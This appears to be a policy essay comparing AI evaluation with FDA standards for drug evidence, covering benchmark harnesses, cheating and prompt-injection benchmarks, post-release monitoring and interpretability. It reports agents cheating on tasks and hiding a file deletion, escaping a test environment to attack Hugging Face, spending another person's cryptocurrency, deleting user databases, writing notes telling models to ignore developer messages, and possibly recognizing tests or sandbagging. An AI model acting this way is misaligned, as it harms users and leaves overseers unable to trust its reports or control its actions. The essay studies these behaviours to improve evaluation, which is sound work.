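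In the table of model scores, the GPT-5.6 Sol figures cover only the public games. The Claude Opus 5 result comes from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, a software project that was promoting its own harness. The GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini figures are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
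| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

The headline of The Next Web's report on the GPT-6 result, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), is only half right. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features and reached only 38.3%, so the later models must be better as well. GPT-6 Astra also did not get its higher score by using more computing, since its best adapted run cost $18,817 and its best standard run cost $26,098.

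The FDA requires a company to standardize the identity, strength and dosage form of the drug it tests, according to paragraph (d) of CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. For an AI system, identity would be the exact version of the model. The closest counterpart to strength is the effort level, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts, and the harness is a fair counterpart to dosage form.

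The harness and the effort level can both change a result a great deal. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, which was better than at low effort, so more effort did not always help. With the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. A regulator that fixed the effort level but not the harness would still not have standardized the product.

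The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its single setup in the summer, saying it makes comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now publishes and labels two scores, because how models compare under the same simple conditions is a different question from how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it.

A regulator would have to match the test setup to the developer's claim. If a developer says its product is useful, the fair test uses the product as sold. If it says the model can't do something dangerous, the test should use the strongest setup anyone can devise, much as toxicologists give animals far larger doses than any patient will take. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation." A developer that hopes for a low score on a dangerous-capability test has little reason to do it well. In the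 Strands result, an outside team got more than three times the standard score from a model already on sale, which shows how much ability weak elicitation can miss.

A regulation that named particular benchmarks could also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and by November the test could no longer distinguish between the best models in their adapted setups. ARC Prize hopes to launch the test's successor in early 2027.

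### Twenty-five scenarios

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work when a shortcut would satisfy the scoring system or the letter of the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

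Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate at 62.8%.

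These numbers are comparable because one organization tested every model on the same scenarios with the same definition of cheating. Readers can seldom compare developers' own reports this way, since each company picks its own tests. With a common protocol, a buyer can see that two models from the same company differ by a factor of nearly eight, and a developer can't hide a bad result by choosing another benchmark.

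A rate of 0.8% is clearly different from one of 62.8%, but the differences between neighbours in the ranking are much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra or the best Gemini model. Gray Swan could make such comparisons more precise by comparing two models' results scenario by scenario, because some scenarios probably produce higher rates in every model.

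An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 has an average rate of 0.8%. Whether that is reassuring depends on the scenario. The rate also doesn't distinguish a trivial shortcut from a disastrous one, because it counts each run only as cheating or not cheating.

Repeating a scenario five times makes the estimate for that scenario more precise, but it doesn't add new situations. Even if Gray Swan had picked its 25 scenarios at random from all the work people give to agents, a model that never cheated in any of them might still cheat in up to about 11% of situations, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. In fact, researchers wrote the scenarios, so nobody can calculate how well they represent real work. They are most informative about the kinds of cheating the researchers thought of.

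The ranking also changes with the hazard. Another of the benchmarks covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Two Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of falling for at least one of 15 attacks.

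The number of attempts is part of the protocol too. Gray Swan's front page lists a 2.9% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra will give help with biological weapons within one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Both figures would describe the same safeguards, so a standard would have to specify which one to use.

### When the model may know it is a test

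Geoffrey Hinton's worry about models that learn to pass evaluations involves evaluation awareness, the researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such a model is like a patient in an unblinded trial. It could look safer than it is, and it could also look less capable than it is by underperforming on a test for dangerous capabilities.

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows how hard this is to rule out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test for that kind of failure. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second flag in the surrounding test software, where the model was not supposed to go. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target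 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as a reason for doubt that GPT-6 Astra may have recognized the trap. The post's author can't rule out that the model is faking. The fall from 48% to zero would look the same whether the model had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

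AISI got a different result when it put GPT-6 Astra through hacking exercises before the release. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real computer was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. To see what the model would try, AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks. The same doubt applies to this result, because a model that realized the environment was simulated might attack more readily, since it could do no harm.

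Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, may not show whether the model recognized a test. In AISI's study of cheating, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. A model could presumably recognize a test without writing about that either.

Testers can make recognition less useful by making tests so similar to real work that the model can't tell them apart. They can also set tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so any success must be cheating. AISI once did this by accident, with a misconfigured hacking task. The model kept trying to get round the problem, and eventually ran code on a service on the open internet and used it to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have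 succeeded against less secure systems.

### What would count as a second test

A developer can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon, but the second run will have the same flaws as the first. A more independent test could use different testers, tasks, or methods.

If another evaluator runs the same tasks, it may catch programming errors, selective reporting and a test harness that inflates the product's scores. It will probably not catch contamination, because the model has still seen the answers. New tasks help with contamination and also show whether a good score extends beyond a narrow set of puzzles. But if the same AI judge grades both sets of tasks, it may miss the same problems in both. A different method, such as red-teaming after a benchmark, a trial with human users or a study of the model's internal workings, takes more effort but is less likely to fail in the same way.

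Some findings have already passed a demanding version of this check. AISI and Dreadnode found AI agents cheating on hacking tasks, Gabor and colleagues measured cheating in programming, and Gray Swan found it in everyday office and software work. These groups used different tasks and grading methods, so the claim that AI agents sometimes cheat is about as well established as any in the field. However, the rates vary so much that no single figure has been replicated.

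The two tests of GPT-6 Astra differed in evaluator, tasks and method, and their results conflicted on whether the model behaved better than its predecessor. Without AISI's test, the public would have had only OpenAI's result of zero. A regulator that put the burden of proof on the developer would treat the claim that the model behaved better as unproven until OpenAI could explain why the results differed.

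### What outside testers can see

Drug companies pay for most of the trials that support their own drugs, so the drug system relies on a regulator that sees the plan and the data and can check the company's analysis, rather than on independent testing. The arrangement for AI is nearly the reverse. Several outside groups run their own tests, but developers largely determine what those groups can see.

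AISI has some of the best access to models. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber filters turned off, which the public could not do. But it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of part of its study of cheating. It published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after The Next Web reported on the model's launch. Customers had not seen the results before then, though OpenAI may have.

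NIST has searched test logs for cheating. Human reviewers confirmed each successful case it reported, but NIST warned that its search tool could have missed others. METR, which ran the trials with programmers, also tests new models. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of how cheating can ruin a test. AISI also worries that faster releases will leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks needed to produce reliable results.

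Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new release, so its public tracker is more useful to buyers than to anyone deciding whether to release a model. Faisal reports that the company pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Those sales are a reason to let someone outside the company see the underlying transcripts, though they don't make its figures wrong. Such access is hard to arrange if the test items must stay secret, but a government institute could hold both in confidence, much as the FDA holds companies' trial data.

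Developers still produce much of the pre-release evidence themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with the model on 17 November, separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to judge whether the model had reached a danger threshold from "additional informational assessments". Drug trials similarly have a primary endpoint, which decides whether the trial has succeeded, and secondary ones. But a drug company has to fix its primary endpoint before it sees the results, and a reader of a system card usually can't tell when the developer decided which tests would count.

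## Evidence from systems already in use

Once a developer releases a system, people try it on millions of tasks that no tester thought of. For drugs, paragraph (e) of the FDA's regulation on adequate and well-controlled studies covers how this kind of experience may be used as evidence. Uncontrolled studies cannot be the sole basis for approving a claim that a drug works, but if carefully conducted and documented, they may corroborate a controlled study and may yield "valuable data regarding safety". The FDA does not consider isolated case reports, "random experience" or reports with too little detail for scientists to evaluate.

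### What a record of use can prove

Most of what a developer learns from a release is random experience in this sense. Under the drug rule, such experience could not prove that a chatbot improves people's work, however many people used it. But AI developers more often need to show that a system is safe, and the rule gives uncontrolled data more weight there. A record of use can refute a claim of safety much more easily than it can support one. One well-documented case in which an agent deletes a customer's database proves that the agent can do so, while a million sessions without a complaint prove much less, because customers may have failed to notice or report the damage.

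The drug rule requires a comparison, but not necessarily an experiment. The FDA notes in its 2026 draft that an adequate and well-controlled investigation can be an observational study, in which investigators compare people who took a drug with people who did not, without deciding who takes it. Regulators use the term "real-world evidence" for conclusions they draw from sources such as medical records and insurance claims.

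A few effects are so obvious that past experience is enough of a comparison. The FDA's regulation gives the example of general anaesthetics, since nobody needs a placebo group to see that a patient is unconscious. Similarly, if a computer has checked a model's proof of a theorem, we can accept that the model can prove theorems without a control group. Whether the model makes mathematicians more productive is much less obvious. The programmers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

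Drug companies can also learn from expanded access, in which seriously ill patients receive a drug before its approval and outside a trial. FDA officials have said such data can supplement trials, case by case, according to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says*. AI developers do something similar when they give a new model to selected organizations first. Those early users are seldom typical, so their experience could supplement a trial but not replace one.

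### Why the raw numbers mislead

An AI agent's overall failure rate can rise even when the agent improves, because customers may start giving it harder tasks. Suppose customers gave the old version easy tasks 90% of the time and hard tasks the rest, and it failed at 1% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The new version fails at only 0.5% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and customers are impressed enough to give it hard tasks half the time. The overall failure rate rises from 2.9% to 7.75%. A drug's label and the need for a prescription limit how far its use can shift like this, but people choose what to do with a general-purpose system.

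Another problem with incident counts is that outsiders rarely know how many uses the incidents came from. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic published more detail, not that its agents misbehaved seven times as often. A regulator that ranked companies by such counts would penalize the ones that disclose the most.

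One person's use of a system can also harm other users and people who never use it. Somebody might post a prompt that defeats a safeguard, for example, or an agent might fill a public website with false information. A comparison between users and non-users would then understate the harm, because both groups suffer from it.

Some of the worst harms may never appear in the data. A patient who has a bad reaction to a drug usually wants to tell a doctor, but a person who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon has strong reason to hide it.

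### Seven chatbots and an election

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 ran into several of these difficulties. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group put voters' real questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in the October data, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

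The testers asked the questions themselves, so they knew the total number of answers and could compare the chatbots with one another. This makes the test much better evidence than a collection of voters' complaints. The test does not show whether chatbots leave voters worse informed, because the testers did not compare them with a search engine or an election office's website. The 13.9% is also a share of the test answers, and the share among answers voters received may differ because some of these chatbots have many more users than others.

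Part of the test used Claude's developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. If so, the interface does not explain Claude's high error rate. Testers could avoid such disputes by asking both versions every question on the same day.

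On 20 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now included information on deadlines and polling places that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). The October figure for ChatGPT may therefore mix answers from before and after the change.

Comparisons over time are just as risky. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without being wrong, so the two headline figures count different things. A reader who compared them might wrongly conclude that chatbots had become twice as accurate in a month. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 400 prompts to each of six models, with versions for ten states. Researchers could measure a trend by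 repeating a fixed set like that every month with the same scoring.

### Turning a release into a controlled study

Developers can avoid many of these problems because they decide who gets which version and when. The simplest method is to give a random half of users the new version, or an added safeguard, and keep the rest on the existing version for a few weeks. Software companies routinely do this to choose between designs.

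A release also provides a far larger sample than any laboratory trial could. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers some harm with the old version, and a regulator wants to rule out a rise to two in 10,000 with the new one. The usual formula for non-inferiority tests requires about 210,000 users in each group. Nobody could recruit that many paid volunteers, but a popular chatbot has that many users within an hour.

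Removing a working safeguard from random users to see who gets hurt would be wrong. A developer that is adding a safeguard anyway can test it more acceptably by staggering the release. It divides users into groups and gives the safeguard to one more group each week, in random order. Investigators then compare the groups that have the safeguard with those still waiting. Both experience the same news and holidays, so these can't explain a difference. If the harm can spread between users, the developer can randomize whole companies or regions, although this leaves fewer independent units to compare. A release that starts with paying customers or one country is also staggered, but the early groups differ from the late ones, which makes the comparison less reliable.

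If every user got the change at once, investigators can compare the product's trend with that of a similar product that didn't change. Suppose harmful answers fall from 40 to 20 per 100,000 conversations after a developer adds a filter, and from 40 to 30 in the other product over the same period. The filter probably accounts for only half of the first product's drop. This estimate assumes that the two products would have followed the same trend without the filter. Nobody can fully check that assumption, so random assignment gives stronger evidence.

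All of these designs need a reliable way to count harms, and complaints are unreliable. Reviewers can instead audit a random sample of conversations, which gives them a rate with a known denominator. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which OpenAI's reasoning models search real conversations for failures that laboratory tests missed, using users' responses as a clue. An angry reply is a good sign that something went wrong. But users don't object to errors they fail to notice or to dangerous help they wanted, so such a search cannot replace a random sample.

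### Six conditions for an outside comparison

A developer that has moved every user to a new version has no one left on the old one to serve as a control group. Drug researchers have a similar problem when a disease is too rare or deadly for them to form a control group, and they may then compare treated patients with people outside the trial. The FDA warns in its 2026 draft that such comparisons often have a high potential for bias, but it lists six conditions under which they can support a claim that a drug works.

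The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes press reports from July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases without consent. Suppose a company's coding agent has this fault and deletes files without permission in 30 of every 10,000 sessions in February. On 1 March the company gives all its customers a new version, and in March the rate is 3 in 10,000. The company wants to claim that the new version caused the drop.

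| Condition in the FDA's draft | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|
| The natural history of the disease is well defined | The old version's rate was steady for months, so it probably would not have fallen by itself |
| The outside group is very similar to the treated group | The February and March customers are mostly the same people and give the agent the same kinds of task |
| Other treatments that affect the outcome are very similar | Neither the company nor its customers changed permissions, filters or other tools at the same time |
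| The endpoint is objective and meaningful, with comparable definition and measurement | Reviewers count deletions from the agent's logs, using one written definition for both months |
| Observation starts at a comparable point | The analysis compares customers' early weeks with each version, since people make more mistakes with an unfamiliar tool |
| The effect, in an analysis planned beforehand, is too large for bias to explain fully | A tenfold drop probably qualifies, but a drop from 30 to 25 would not |

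The company could use its logs to count deletions consistently and check whether the earlier rate was steady. It would have more trouble showing that nothing else had changed. Customers who had read about lost files might restrict what the agent could access, which would reduce deletions whichever version they used. The company could look separately at customers who changed no settings, and if their deletion rate also fell tenfold, the claim would be fairly convincing.

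Many other claims would fail. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people used earlier models to make progress towards a biological weapon, so a developer would have no natural history to compare with. A gain like the one in the Sierra Leone tutoring trial, about a quarter of a standard deviation, would be too small, because a difference in motivation between two groups of students could easily produce it.

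Even a company that met all six conditions might not deserve the exception. The FDA's regulation usually reserves historical controls for special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality. A software company can nearly always keep some customers on the old version for another two weeks. If it chose not to, a regulator would have little reason to accept the weaker historical comparison.

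### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is letting some medical AI systems into use in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

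Nolla's AI has something close to a drug's indication, which makes it much easier to evaluate than a general-purpose system. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it, and the state does not endorse or approve the technology. The company may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. State-vetted outside auditors can receive data with patients' names removed to check the company's statistics.

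Still, 500 patients are too few to rule out rare errors. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and finding none in 500 would lower that bound only to 0.6%. In the weekly checks, a physician who reviewed 20 prescriptions a week would need almost three years to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000.

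The reviews also measure whether a doctor agrees with the AI, which is a surrogate for whether the patient's skin improves. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a prescription he or she would not have written. Since acne often improves by itself, good results among the AI's patients would not show that it had prescribed well. The state could get much better evidence by randomly assigning patients to the AI or to a human prescriber, and asking dermatologists to judge photographs without knowing which patients the AI treated.

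Another Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Legion renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has explicit pass marks. Clinicians review the first 250 cases before anything goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 cases afterwards, with a pass mark of 99%, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Pass marks are useful because they define failure in advance, but luck can still affect the result. If clinicians would disagree with the AI 3% of the time, it would pass the 250-case stage about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the 1,000-case stage, but the errors in that stage would already have reached patients.

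In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah that uses an AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the Office of AI Policy to suspend the pilot, and the office declined, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. TechRepublic cites an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found meaningful guardrails in the pilot but limited evidence from before its launch.

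Releasing a system in stages limits how many people it can hurt. But these pilots have no control group, so their results could not show that an AI prescribes as well as a doctor.

### Nineteen incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published accounts of 19 incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model under test found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model, summarizing its own work, had included directions to ignore developer messages.

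These accounts are more useful than most case reports because OpenAI had the models' logs and written reasoning. They show that such models can exceed their permissions without a malicious user. However, they do not establish how often customers would encounter this behaviour, because the incidents that Forlini and Fried and Sabin describe arose largely in training, testing and internal work, and nobody has published the number of runs they came from.

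The dates don't show whether the models have behaved better since May and June, when most of the incidents happened. OpenAI added four June incidents in October, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. If incidents take two or three months to come to light, an October count will miss many from August and September. OpenAI also cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, which may have prevented some incidents. Press accounts disagree on when the earliest incident occurred. Forlini dates it to January, while Fried and Sabin, writing in September, put one in October, which must mean October 2025.

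OpenAI disclosed the incidents voluntarily. Under the process that Fried and Sabin describe, any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases can take longer.

How a company classifies an event can determine whether the public hears of it. OpenAI says it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE, the company saw this as another instance of misalignment it had already documented, and outside researchers made it public. Some states now require developers to report serious incidents, but Fortune (2026) cites a watchdog's view that US transparency laws would not cover events like this one.

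### What drug safety monitoring can detect

Drug companies have less choice about what to report. After a drug is approved, the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* (1985) require the company to tell the agency about any serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days of learning of it, whether or not the company thinks the drug caused it. Doctors and patients can also send reports to the FDA.

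Reports of suspected drug side effects are good at revealing harms that are rare, severe and unusual, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person. They don't reliably reveal a modest rise in a common problem, such as heart attacks, because each case could easily have happened without the drug. They also can't provide a rate, because no one reports the patients who took the drug without harm.

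Sentinel, a network that Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build, supplies the missing denominator by letting the agency analyse the insurance claims and health records of many millions of people. After the blood thinner dabigatran was approved in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported more of its bleeds because it was new. A later FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for more of the differences between the groups, found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut.

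AI incident reporting is closer to the doctors' reports than to Sentinel. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to classify press articles, so it can pick up a striking failure, such as a deleted database, only after a journalist has written about it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that public accounts often contain too little information to grade an incident properly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as activity logs and details of the tools an agent uses, and give it to investigators on request. This information would make individual reports much better, but it would not produce incident rates.

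A regulator could get incident rates by copying Sentinel's design. Sentinel's partners, such as insurers, keep their own records, run the FDA's analysis on them and send back summary results. AI developers could do the same with their logs. The regulator might ask every developer how many sessions its agents ran last month and in how many of those an agent deleted a file without permission. It would not have to read anyone's conversations, but it would need a way to check the answers, because developers, unlike insurers, would be reporting on their own products.

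Usage logs would work best as evidence about agents, because they record what the agents did. Insurance records can include both a prescription and a later hospital stay, whereas a chat log ends with the conversation. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, the log contains the wrong answer but not whether the voter then missed the election. To measure such harms, researchers would have to follow up a sample of users or link the logs to other records, which would be much more intrusive.

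Agents' logs may also become harder to interpret. OpenAI could explain the cryptocurrency incident in detail because the model had written out its doubts about whether it had permission. Fortune reports that when the company evaluated its newer Astra model, it found that the written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Investigators could still see that such a model had made an unauthorized payment, but might not be able to tell whether it had misunderstood its permissions or ignored them.

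## One trial plus confirmatory evidence, and what could confirm an AI result

Much of the evidence about AI systems falls short of an adequate and well-controlled study. Under the drug law, evidence of this kind can't replace the first controlled trial, but since 1997 the FDA has had explicit authority to accept it in place of a second.

### The sentence Congress added

Section 115 of the FDA Modernization Act added one sentence to the definition of substantial evidence. The FDA may now treat one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus "confirmatory evidence" as substantial evidence if it determines, "based on relevant science", that together they are enough to establish effectiveness. Congress headed the provision "Clarification of the Number of Required Clinical Investigations for Approval" (*105th Congress Public Law 115*). The FDA had already approved some drugs on a single trial,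 so lawmakers could present the change as confirming the agency's existing practice.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the FDA, so even a company with one good trial and plenty of supporting evidence has no right to approval. The company can collect the supporting evidence before or after the trial. *Long-Awaited Guidance on FDAMA 115* (Raver, Valentine and Sasinowski, 2023) points out that the law doesn't define confirmatory evidence, so the FDA has had to work out what the term covers.

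### Three attempts at a definition

The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) begins with the reasons for wanting a second trial. A result may be due to chance or to a bias that nobody noticed, it may depend on the habits of one clinic, and occasionally an investigator commits fraud. The agency wanted independent support for a result, which an exact repeat of the first trial might not provide.

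Most of the support it had in mind came from other controlled trials, such as trials in another stage of the same disease. It would generally accept a trial with no such support only if the drug prevented something as serious as death and a second trial was practically or ethically impossible.

The FDA also described a misleading trial of vesnarinone, a drug for heart failure. In this placebo-controlled trial at several centres, the drug appeared to cut deaths by 60%, a result that chance would very rarely produce. When investigators tested the same dose again, it raised deaths by 26%. The FDA had already refused to approve the drug because the other data didn't fit. Higher doses seemed to work less well, patients felt no better, and measurements of their circulation showed no effect. In this case, the supporting evidence was a better guide than the main trial's statistics.

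In a later draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023), the FDA listed seven kinds of confirmatory evidence and said there could be others. Under the draft, a more persuasive trial needs less confirmatory evidence. The FDA also reminded companies that they must submit all relevant data, including data that count against the drug.

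The June 2026 draft sets out two routes:

- **An adequate trial plus strong confirmatory evidence.** The FDA generally expects the strong evidence to come from other controlled trials, either of the same drug in a related disease or of approved drugs in the same class.
- **A "highly persuasive" trial plus early-phase evidence.** The trial should enrol a broad population at several sites, measure an outcome such as death or irreversible harm, and give consistent results across subgroups and secondary endpoints. The early data that justified starting the trial may then be confirmation enough.

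The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), sees this as a move away from the sliding scale, because a company now generally needs either a strong trial or strong confirmatory evidence. The agency has not withdrawn the 2023 draft, which has more detail on the kinds of evidence, so the firm advises companies to read both drafts.

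The second route comes close to accepting one trial by itself, since nearly every company has early-phase data. A chart prepared for Congress in *Supporting Documents for Frank Sasinowski’s May 20, 2014 Testimony* (Sasinowski, 2014) listed a single very persuasive trial as a separate option, for cases where a second trial would be difficult on practical or ethical grounds. In the 2026 draft, that difficulty is only one factor among several.

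The draft also gives biology a smaller role than Prasad and Makary did when they argued that it could provide much of the confirmation a second trial would. The draft treats evidence of mechanism as an example of "regulatory flexibility", which the FDA applies mainly to diseases that are severe, rare or without a good treatment.

### How much a trial has to prove

The FDA's 2026 draft guidance would set a stricter significance threshold when a drug's prior probability of working is low. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft also allows a looser threshold in some cases, such as when strong confirmatory evidence already supports the drug.

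The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds after a positive trial = odds before × (power / false-positive rate)

With 90% power and a significance threshold of 0.025, a positive trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 36. A drug that started at even odds ends at 36 to 1, a 97.3% chance of working. A regulator who wants that much assurance for every drug has to set the threshold according to each drug's starting odds.

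| Prior probability that the drug works | Threshold needed for 97.3% afterwards |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.0028 |
| 1% | 0.00025 |

Confirmatory evidence raises the prior probability that a drug works. If a laboratory finding is nine times as likely for a working drug as for an inert one, it raises a 10% prior to 50%, and the usual threshold for the trial is strict enough again. The odds can be multiplied by the strength of the finding and of the trial result in either order, which fits the law's acceptance of confirmatory evidence from before or after the trial. But this multiplication is valid only if errors in the finding and the trial are independent.

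Even without a prior for an AI safety claim, a regulator can ask how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This is worth asking about each of the seven kinds of evidence in the 2023 draft.

| Kind of evidence | A case where it could support a drug trial | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Related indication | Trials in rheumatoid arthritis, for a drug against psoriatic arthritis | Tests on neighbouring tasks |
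| Mechanism | The drug replaces an enzyme whose absence causes the disease | Research on the model's inner workings |
| Animal model | An antibiotic works in a well-established animal infection | Smaller models and scaling trends |
| Same class | Several approved drugs act the same way with the same effect | Earlier models of the family |
| Natural history | Untreated patients elsewhere decline as the control group did | Rates of harm without AI |
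| Real-world data | Reliable health records or insurance claims | Monitoring after release |
| Expanded access | Detailed records of emergency patients who got an antidote early | Restricted early release |

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers think testing behaviour isn't enough and that AI also needs evidence of mechanism. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes this view. A model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere, but a researcher who understood its internal computations might still catch the problem. Interpretability is the field that studies those computations.

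One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how auditors use probes and related methods to look for hidden goals, and notes that audits have recovered objectives that researchers had planted in a model. These audits are a valuable check because the researchers knew the right answer, but they don't show that auditors would find a goal that arose by accident and that nobody expected.

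An accurate probe is also weak evidence about what a model will do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) collects several reasons, including that probes for grammar don't carry over well from one subject area to another and that a probe can pick up information the model holds but never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) is named for the second problem.

Researchers learn more by changing the model and watching what happens. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which researchers identified the parameters critical for a model's safety, about 3% of the total, and removed them. This compromised the model's safety with little effect on its usefulness. That is much closer to the enzyme example, because the researchers acted on the suspected cause and the behaviour changed. The result also suggests that anyone with a copy of the model could remove its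 safety training in the same way.

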